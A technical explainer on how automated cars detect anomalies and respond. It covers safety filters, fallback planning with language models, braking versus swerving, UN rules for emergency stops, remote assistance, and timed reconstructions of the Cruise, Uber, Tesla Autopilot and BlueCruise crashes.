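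Changing the command as little as possible can therefore lead to a late and harsh stop. One remedy, called a control barrier function, limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The margin h is the distance minus v²/12, and the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

With k set to 1 per second, the filter starts braking at 53 metres, and the deceleration builds up gradually. A higher k lets the car get closer before the filter brakes.

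When the set of safe states is too complicated to write as a formula, a predictive safety filter plans a short trajectory that satisfies the constraints and takes its command from that trajectory. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested several kinds of runtime protection around the same driving network on 160 simulated routes with many unusual situations. The driving score rewards progress and penalises infractions.

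| Protection | Routes completed successfully | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Braking when a safe distance is violated | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Predictive filter, speed only | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Predictive filter, speed and steering | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| Slowing down when the network is uncertain | 46.3% | 67.6 |

Every form of protection reduced the number of routes completed. In one example, the speed-only filter braked for an obstacle, and the car then stood still until time ran out. This may well be better than a crash, but the car needs a way to continue. The advice to slow down for an unfamiliar scene has the same problem. Letting the filter steer gave the car a way around obstacles, but the lower driving score may reflect new collisions from unsafe sideways moves.

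These results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned filter could perform, because they come from the developers of a competing method, who ran each route once.

### Keeping a fallback open

A car can also plan ahead to keep its options open while it works out what an anomaly means. This matters when the car uses a language model for this, because the model may take several seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, developed such a method, called AESOP, mainly for drones.

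A fast detector flags scenes unlike those the vehicle has recorded before. A slower language model then decides whether the anomaly is harmless and, if not, which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the planner calculates a path to each available fallback, such as two alternative landing sites, and requires these paths to be identical for as long as the model may take to answer. The vehicle can therefore follow the shared part while it waits and still reach any of the fallbacks when the answer arrives.

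A car could do the same. Suppose it is travelling at 130 km/h when it detects something strange 200 metres ahead, and the model takes 3 seconds to assess it. If the car holds its speed, it covers 108 metres in that time. It then has 92 metres left but needs 163 to stop at 4 m/s². If it instead brakes at 2.5 m/s² while it waits, it slows to 103 km/h and has just enough room left to stop at 4 m/s². If the object turns out to be harmless, the car has lost only a little time.

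Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle always has at least one reachable fallback and arrives at the chosen one within a fixed time. The proof assumes that a fallback is reachable at the start, that the planner's model of the vehicle's motion is correct, and that the language model never exceeds its time limit.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, but in real queries GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason through a scene. A car at 130 km/h covers 682 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds. Both models are old, but *AutoAgent0* reports delays of seconds with models from 2026.

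The guarantee doesn't cover the model's judgement of whether a fallback is needed. In a written test about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. In the other 11% of dangerous cases, the vehicle would have continued without using the fallbacks available to it.

*AutoAgent0* describes a newer system that lets a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, choose from a library of manoeuvres such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. A rule-based checker must approve each manoeuvre before the car carries it out. If the checker rejects one, the model receives the reason and tries again. The next table shows the effect of adding each part to the driving network.

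| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a separate check of what is in the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checker alone prevented most collisions but often left the car without an acceptable plan. Recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but nearly tripled the collision rate from its lowest value, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. A designer could use these manoeuvres when the car is stuck in a quiet street and omit them where waiting is safe.

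On the same 160 routes used to test the filters, the full system completed 83.8%, compared with 48.8% for an adapted version of AESOP. Giving AESOP the same library of fallback manoeuvres raised its completion rate to 61.3%, so part of its disadvantage came from having too few fallbacks.

### Braking or swerving

At high speed, a car can often steer around an obstacle that is too close to stop for. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v² / (2a).

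To swerve, the car has to move sideways by a distance y. It accelerates sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and slows its sideways movement in the second half, so that it ends up pointing straight ahead. With a sideways acceleration of a_y, each half covers y/2, and the whole manoeuvre takes

t = 2√(y / a_y)

In that time the car travels v × t forwards, so

swerving distance = 2v√(y / a_y)

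Setting the two distances equal gives the speed above which swerving needs less room:

v = 4a√(y / a_y)

Steering around an obstacle takes less distance than braking to a stop at speeds above 17 m/s, or about 61 km/h, assuming braking at 6 m/s², a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and a sideways move of 2 metres. For a full lane change of 3.5 metres, the threshold rises to 81 km/h.

| Speed | Braking distance | Swerving 2 m | Swerving 3.5 m |
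|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 10 m | 16 m | 21 m |
| 60 km/h | 23 m | 24 m | 31 m |
| 80 km/h | 41 m | 31 m | 42 m |
| 100 km/h | 64 m | 39 m | 52 m |
| 130 km/h | 109 m | 51 m | 68 m |

The table leaves out reaction times, which make little difference to the comparison if the brakes and the steering respond equally fast. Pek and Althoff use a shorter swerving time, √(2y / a_y), because their formula allows the car to be moving sideways still when it clears the obstacle. That would lower the crossover for a 2-metre move to 43 km/h, but the car would have to straighten up after passing the obstacle.

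The crossover speed falls on a slippery road, from 61 to 43 km/h if the available braking and sideways acceleration are both halved. A lower crossover speed doesn't make swerving safer on ice, because the car needs more room to brake or swerve and can easily slide.

Braking is still usually the better choice, mainly because it reduces the impact speed even when it doesn't prevent a collision. Suppose an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead of a car doing 80 km/h. The car needs 31 metres of road to swerve 2 metres sideways, so it would just clear the obstacle. If it brakes instead, it hits the obstacle at 31 km/h, with about 15% of its original kinetic energy. But if the swerve goes wrong, the car may hit the obstacle, or something in the next lane, at close to 80 km/h.

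Before swerving, the car must check the next lane, including for any motorcycle coming up from behind. Braking mostly requires checking the road ahead, although a vehicle close behind still matters. A short burst of braking is also easier to undo than a swerve if the alarm was false.

Pek and Althoff's planner first checks whether braking alone is enough, and considers swerving only if it isn't. They say passengers usually prefer braking in an emergency. In one of their tests, a BMW was travelling at 45 km/h when a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder, a manoeuvre it could start about a quarter of a second later than braking.

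The car can also do both, within the limits of its grip:

available braking = √(total grip² − sideways acceleration²)

On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, the tires can provide a total acceleration of about 7.4 m/s² for braking and steering. A swerve at 4 m/s² leaves 6.2 m/s² for braking. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, the same swerve uses all the grip, and the car can't brake until the swerve ends.

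### United Nations rules for emergency manoeuvres

The United Nations lane-keeping regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The manoeuvre may combine braking and swerving, and the regulation counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. If a fault has weakened the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for what still works. It ends only when the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. If the car has stopped, it turns on its hazard lights and may later drive off again by itself.

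Crossing a lane marking is subject to much stricter conditions:

- The car must have enough information about what is in front, beside and behind it to judge the danger.
- Crossing must be at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for everyone else.
- The car must not hit anyone in its new path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.
- If it could detect the danger before the collision became imminent, it should aim to avoid crossing at all.
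- It should return to its own lane afterwards, and unless national rules differ, it must indicate if it intends to cross by more than 30 centimetres.

A car that first detects a stationary obstacle at 200 metres should brake in time and stay in its lane. Crossing the lane marking is for obstacles that appear too close to stop for, such as a box that falls from a lorry 50 metres ahead. At 100 km/h, the car needs 64 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², but only 39 metres to move 2 metres sideways.

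A system that can't meet these conditions can swerve only within its lane, which seldom achieves much because a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane can move only 85 centimetres before it reaches the marking.

The regulation also requires that, when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

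### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

The best evidence that automatic braking works on public roads comes from human-driven cars. IIHS has found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. The benefits of lane-departure and lane-keeping systems appear smaller, partly because many drivers switch them off.

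A self-driving car can't count on the same benefit from emergency braking as an ordinary car. A driver's distraction doesn't affect the radar or camera, so emergency braking often compensates when the driver is looking away. But a self-driving car's emergency system may depend on the same sensors and software that have just missed the obstacle.

### Interventions without cause

A checker that allows for everything other road users might do will sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Pek and Althoff measured how often this happens on a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in afternoon traffic. A person drove, and the researchers later ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the main system's plans. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they published.

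| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The checker didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software failed to find an emergency path | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

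More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary. The checks ran about four times a second, and one event could cause several failures in a row, as the vehicle that left the map did. The 101 failed checks, one every 14 seconds in an average drive of 23 minutes, came from fewer separate events. All the unjustified failures together lasted only about 12 seconds. The longest would have slowed the car by 30% over 1.75 seconds, and Pek and Althoff expect that passengers would hardly have noticed.

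That may be true in town. On a motorway, a car losing 30% of its speed would slow from 130 to 91 km/h, and the driver behind would notice. Engineers could probably prevent most of the unjustified interventions by adding right-of-way rules and using more reliable software. The justified ones would also change, because a self-driving car shouldn't follow as closely as this driver did.

Designers can reduce unneeded interventions by considering fewer possible actions by other road users, but they give up part of the safety guarantee. If they rule out an oncoming car turning across the road, the checker does not brake for that possibility, and the self-driving car has no protection if it happens.

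### When the checker has the same wrong picture

Even if a checker proves that a path avoids every obstacle on its list, the car can still hit an obstacle missing from the list. If the main system misses one barrier in 10,000, a checker that uses the same list misses the same barriers. Adding a separate detector that misses one barrier in 100 would reduce the combined miss rate to one in a million if the two failed independently. Their failures are seldom fully independent, because fog or low sun can blind several sensors at once.

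In the *AutoAgent0* simulations, adding the separate scene check to the rule-based checker nearly halved the collision rate. The scene check compares camera and lidar data and uses the vision-language model to judge whether the detected objects make sense. It also let the car complete more routes by removing false detections. When the researchers gave the full system perfect information from the simulator, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. They identify perception as the main remaining bottleneck.

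Even with perfect information, there were still 0.11 collisions per route, so perception wasn't the only problem. A designer can use the same test to decide what to improve first. If perfect perception hardly changes the result, better sensors won't help much, and the rules or the manoeuvres need work.

### Fallbacks that are unsafe in context

A manoeuvre that is safe on an empty test track can be dangerous elsewhere. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street but a poor one in the middle of a junction or on a railway crossing. In Pek's left-turn scene, the checker allowed emergency paths to end only before or after the junction. It had this restriction because the researchers had defined the junction as an unsuitable place to stop, and somebody has to do the same for every other such place. (Choosing where to stop when nobody takes over is a larger problem of its own.)

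Even a simple fallback controller depends on its surroundings. One that follows the lane markings while braking cannot steer by them if they have disappeared, and their disappearance may be the anomaly that triggered it. The car therefore has to check that a fallback's requirements still hold before relying on it. A controller that only brakes and holds the steering straight needs less information, but on a bend it will leave the road if the stop takes too long.

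Checks that look only for collisions can also approve a plan that is wrong for other reasons. Tsai and Hariri gave simulated cars faulty instructions that made them skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of time. Monitors that checked only physical safety detected none of these faults, because the cars weren't about to hit anything. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip within the rules detected 59% of them. It raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73% and cut the share in which a car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

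The Waymo cars that drove into the closure on Route 101 didn't hit anything. A checker that tested only for obstacles in the road ahead might have approved their path. To stop them, it would have needed information about the lane closure.

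## Stopping the car when nobody takes over

Automatic braking or swerving can get a car past an immediate danger, but somebody still has to drive it afterwards. If the driver of a Level 3 car hasn't responded ten seconds or more after the takeover request, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and brings itself to a stop. A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so it must also be able to stop itself. Stopping lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because other traffic can hit a stationary car.

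### The manoeuvre step by step

Under the United Nations lane-keeping regulation, the manoeuvre runs as follows:

1. The hazard lights come on, and the car warns the driver with a visual signal and a sound, vibration or both.
2. The car picks the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. The candidates include its own lane, the slowest lane, the hard shoulder, a refuge and the ground beside the road.
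3. It slows down, aiming for no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or if there is a severe failure.
4. If the chosen place is in another lane and the car is able to change lanes, it does so. The indicators replace the hazard lights during the lane change.
5. Once the car is stationary, the system switches itself off and leaves the hazard lights on. The car can't drive away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

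The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. A car that can't change lanes during the manoeuvre may use automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h. (These are the 2023 rules. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that the United Nations might amend in June 2026.)

The lane change normally can't begin in the first 3 seconds, which gives following drivers time to notice that something is wrong. This wait affects how hard the car should brake. Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h in the middle lane of three and has to cross two lane markings to reach the hard shoulder. Under the regulation, sideways acceleration should be at most 1 m/s², so each 3.5-metre move takes at least 3.7 seconds. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it will stop 6 seconds after the initial wait, before it can finish the second move. At 2 m/s², it has 15 seconds after the wait, but it travels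 326 metres before stopping instead of 163.

The rules also allow a smaller gap for a lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre than for an ordinary one. If the car has slowed to 80 km/h and another vehicle is approaching at 110 km/h in the slower lane, an ordinary lane change needs a gap of about 37 metres. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, 24 metres is enough, and the other driver may have to brake at 3.7 m/s². Changing lanes to reach a safer stopping place can therefore put other people at some risk, and the regulation allows it only if it reduces the overall risk.

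### Lane, hard shoulder or refuge

Stopping in lane is the simplest option for a faulty car, since it only has to brake and follow the road, but it leaves the car where other drivers least expect a stationary vehicle. Stopping on a hard shoulder takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to see behind it and change lanes at least once. A refuge, called an emergency area on English motorways, is a separate bay beside the road. If the next one is a mile away, a car doing 60 km/h needs more than a minute and a half to reach it. Driving for that long may be reasonable after the loss of one sensor, but not after a brake failure.

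The hard shoulder is less safe than it looks. National Highways' *NH Road Safety Performance Overview 2024* counts 391 deaths on the main English motorways from 2020 to 2024. In 23 of them, about one in 17, a vehicle was on a hard shoulder, entering it or leaving it. Nobody died in an emergency area on the motorways that rely on them. This favours emergency areas, but the figures don't include how many vehicles stopped in each place, so they don't show the risk per stop.

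The same problem affects the rates at which moving vehicles hit stopped ones.

| Type of road | Injury collisions with stopped vehicles per 100 million vehicle miles, 2020–24 |
|---|---|
| Conventional motorway, with a hard shoulder | 0.17 |
| Motorway with every lane open to traffic and no hard shoulder | 0.22 |
| Dual carriageway A-road | 0.49 |

The rate is about 30% higher without a hard shoulder, and National Highways found strong evidence that the difference is real. The gap may be wider for fatal and serious collisions. The road safety charity IAM RoadSmart said an earlier National Highways report, covering 2018 to 2022, showed that these collisions with stopped vehicles happened at almost twice the rate on motorways without a hard shoulder as on conventional ones.

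Roadside technology helps a little. English motorways without a hard shoulder have radar that detects stopped vehicles and automatically triggers a warning sign for approaching drivers, according to National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024). The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports that in 2025 tests the radar detected 85% of stopped vehicles and took an average of 16.2 seconds to detect them. A vehicle at 70 mph covers about 500 metres in that time. Drivers closer than that when the car stops get no help from the sign, so they depend on seeing the car's hazard lights.

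Brake, another road safety charity, tells people never to sit in a car on the hard shoulder, because a vehicle could hit it from behind at high speed. It tells them to get out and wait on the verge. A driver who has had a stroke can't do that. Such drivers are the most likely to need an automatic stop, and where the car stops matters more for them than it does after an ordinary breakdown.

The best place to stop also depends on the fault. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to halt at once. The new United Nations rules for automated driving systems do not prescribe a stopping place. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*,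 the car could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

### When a Level 2 driver doesn't respond

A partially automated car can't simply switch off its driving system if the driver has passed out, because nobody would be steering. United Nations Regulation 171 allows 18 seconds between the driver looking away and the start of the automatic stop, and a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres in that time.

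Manufacturers differ in what the car does next. General Motors' Super Cruise stops the car in its lane, turns on the hazard lights and contacts the company's emergency call service. The call is valuable because a driver having a medical emergency still needs help after the car stops. On some models, Volkswagen's Emergency Assist can move the car to the outermost lane before stopping, if traffic allows.

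The Level 2 case is easier than an anomaly in one respect, because the car is usually still working when the driver isn't responding. It can probably keep to its lane long enough to slow down gently. However, a Level 2 system relies on its driver to notice what it misses, and nobody is doing that during this stop.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A car's automatic response can do more harm than the collision that triggered it. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

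Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi braked, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph (30 km/h) when it hit the woman. It ran over her and stopped, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

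The software had detected a collision but mistook it for a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of the lane after that kind of collision. One camera showed the woman's legs, but the software didn't identify or track her as a person under the car. The car finally stopped when it detected abnormal wheel movement, which it treated as a fault.

The first impact left the taxi very little time to react, but the dragging was avoidable. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging, because the car covered those 6 metres in about three and a half seconds, assuming it sped up and slowed down evenly.

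Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023 so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that rare, so engineers have to look for it, for example by simulating collisions in which a person ends up under the car.

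California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and said the company had not told it about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video but had connection problems, and that they never described the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

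Staying still can also be fatal, so it isn't always the right response after a collision. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. With the warning lights flashing and the gates down, it reversed through a gate arm to get clear, damaging the barrier. There is no report of a train hitting the car. A rule against moving off without manual input would have left it on the tracks.

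A car should therefore move only when the reason for moving outweighs the danger. After any impact, it should stay put by default until it or a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath or alongside. It could make an exception for an approaching train, but not to clear a blocked city lane. The lane-keeping regulation partly covers this by requiring the car to respond to any collision that a careful human driver would notice, for instance by stopping if national law requires it. The Cruise taxi did stop after its collision, but it caused harm when it moved again.

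### Remote staff in place of a driver

Operators of driverless taxis employ people in control rooms to help when a car is stuck. SAE International distinguishes two kinds of help. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, and the car keeps driving itself. For example, a car facing a row of cones might send pictures to a person, who chooses which side to pass, and the car then plans its own path. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

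Communication delay matters much more for remote driving, because the operator sees an old picture and the command arrives late:

distance travelled before the car responds = speed × (video delay + operator's reaction time + command delay)

Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for American staff and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way and the operator takes one second to react, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 21 metres before it responds to the operator. Delays can also be longer than the median, and the connection can drop out. A stationary car waiting for advice loses only time, but it must check the scene again before acting on the answer.

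Waymo told the senator that its remote staff advise the cars and don't drive them. It had about 70 of these assistants, some of them in the Philippines, on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Tesla told the same inquiry that its staff could drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. The low limit makes sense, since a car at that speed travels less than 7 metres during the same delays.

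Wrong advice from a remote assistant can still be dangerous. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Much like a driver looking up from a book, a remote assistant has only a few seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene.

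### The Connected Dependability Cage

Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research design that links onboard monitors to a human operator.

In one design, a function monitor compares the objects that several perception models detect, but only within a safe zone around the car that grows with its speed and braking distance. An anomaly monitor checks whether the camera image contains something unlike the training data. When the models' results differ, the car is meant to exclude the inconsistent model. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car is meant to switch to a simpler method that identifies objects by the size and shape of their lidar outlines. It can then continue with restrictions or stop.

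If the car can't resolve the problem, a control centre alerts a human operator and makes them responsible for the car's safety. The operator can view the camera and lidar data, change the car's driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive remotely or send someone to the scene. Responsibility returns to the car only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop once the box was inside the safe zone. With only two models, a majority vote can't identify which one is wrong, so stopping was sensible.

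In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and stopped the car. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. In normal driving, the main system would then have to stop for the person by itself.

The researchers gave no detection or false alarm rates for these demonstrations. They also did not test the switch to the simpler perception method or measure how quickly an operator could understand an alert and act on it. Until someone measures that response time, the safest reading of the design is that the car should stop first and the operator should then decide what happens next.

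### Driverless cars that block the road

A car that responds to a problem by stopping can block traffic if it can't get going again. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had reached 15 American cities by August, and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't programmed to handle. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes one case in which two Waymos stood at a junction for 50 minutes, and a woman stuck behind them eventually called the police.

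Groups of cars can also fail together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that answers came late, and some cars sat waiting at junctions.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 140 a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to ask once every 21 minutes. If 500 cars in a blackout each ask once every two minutes, they send 250 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 110 a minute. Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, so it is better to have the cars ask less often. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic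 lights are out.

Advice cannot get every stranded car moving again. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours during holiday gridlock in July 2026. A car with a flat battery needs a tow truck, which may be stuck in the same jam. The cars should have left for a charger, or parked out of the way, while they still had enough power.

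The largest of these cases happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police as its source for the breakdown and reports that some passengers were inside for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The timing suggests a shared cause, such as a software or network fault. Each car may have followed a reasonable rule by stopping, but a hundred stationary cars can block roads that ambulances need. Fleet operators therefore have to test what happens when many cars stop at once, and passengers need a way out that doesn't depend on the failed system.

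These cases don't show how often driverless cars stop in dangerous places, and the new United Nations rules may not produce that figure either. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting requirements, noted that the draft rules did not require manufacturers to report a successful stop in an unsafe location, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to it. If that gap remains, a stop across a junction could count as a safe outcome.

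## What crash investigations show about timing

Investigators can often time the events before a crash to within a fraction of a second, because automated cars record what their sensors detected and what the driver did. The table gives these times for four crashes, in seconds before impact. In each one, the person in the driver's seat was supposed to be watching the road, so the crashes are evidence about supervising automation rather than about Level 3 takeover requests.

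| Crash | Hazard first detectable | Car warned of the hazard | Person first steered or braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | 5.6 (by radar) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ford with BlueCruise, San Antonio, 2024 | about 12 (by eye) | no known warning | never |
| Ford with BlueCruise, Philadelphia, 2024 | about 5 (by eye) | 0.2 at most | never |
| Xiaomi SU7, Anhui, 2025 | unknown | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

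### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. In the next table, the distances and the braking needed to stop are approximate, calculated from the speeds the NTSB published.

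| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle | 108 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Expected this "vehicle" to continue along the next lane | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, also continuing along the next lane | 48 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around it | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
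| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently | 4 m | impossible |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for a gentle stop. The software failed to predict her path because it discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. It then treated her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

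Uber had built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when the delay began, and the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres before the delay ended.

Removing the delay would not have been enough. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and if that couldn't prevent a collision, it only sounded an alert and slowed gently. Without the delay, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds' warning instead of 0.2. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at about 28 km/h rather than 63, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. But the car could not brake that hard immediately, because another rule limited how quickly braking could increase,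 and reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds at the permitted rate.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 of them, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

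The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the car's camera had, which showed her only in the last 2 seconds before the impact.

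Prediction, warning, supervision and correction all failed in this crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it, and to brake up to its limit even when a collision was unavoidable. The company also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car.

### Tesla Autopilot

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after cars using this Level 2 system hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. Fortune (2022) reported its early findings. Where video was available, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of 8 seconds. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash.

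At 110 km/h, a car travels 31 metres in a second, so the disengagement came far too late to hand over control. It also affects crash statistics, because counting only crashes with Autopilot on at impact would leave out many of these crashes. NHTSA therefore requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

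| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, a driver who was watching the road had at least 5 seconds to notice the hazard and brake. A driver who was reading would have been much worse off. Even if the car had requested a takeover as soon as the hazard became visible, only 19 of the 109 crashes would have allowed the 10-second wait that the United Nations requires at Level 3. In the other 90, the car would have had to brake or steer by itself.

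In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's attention requirements at the time, so the checks did not ensure a timely response. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 earlier crashes in which the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. In most of the emergency-vehicle crashes, the car gave a collision warning only just before impact.

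In another group of 55 crashes, from the more detailed part of the review, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane, and 43 of the 55 crashed within 5 seconds. A clear signal that the automatic steering had switched off might have prevented some of these crashes. Letting drivers adjust the steering without switching it off, as the competing systems NHTSA tested did, would probably have been better.

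Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023, accepting that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The crashes in its analysis happened before the recall, so they can't show whether the remedy worked.

### Two Fords with BlueCruise

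Both BlueCruise crashes happened at night in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway. The San Antonio crash killed one person and the Philadelphia crash killed two. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or swerved. The investigation is complete, and NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the timing in detail.

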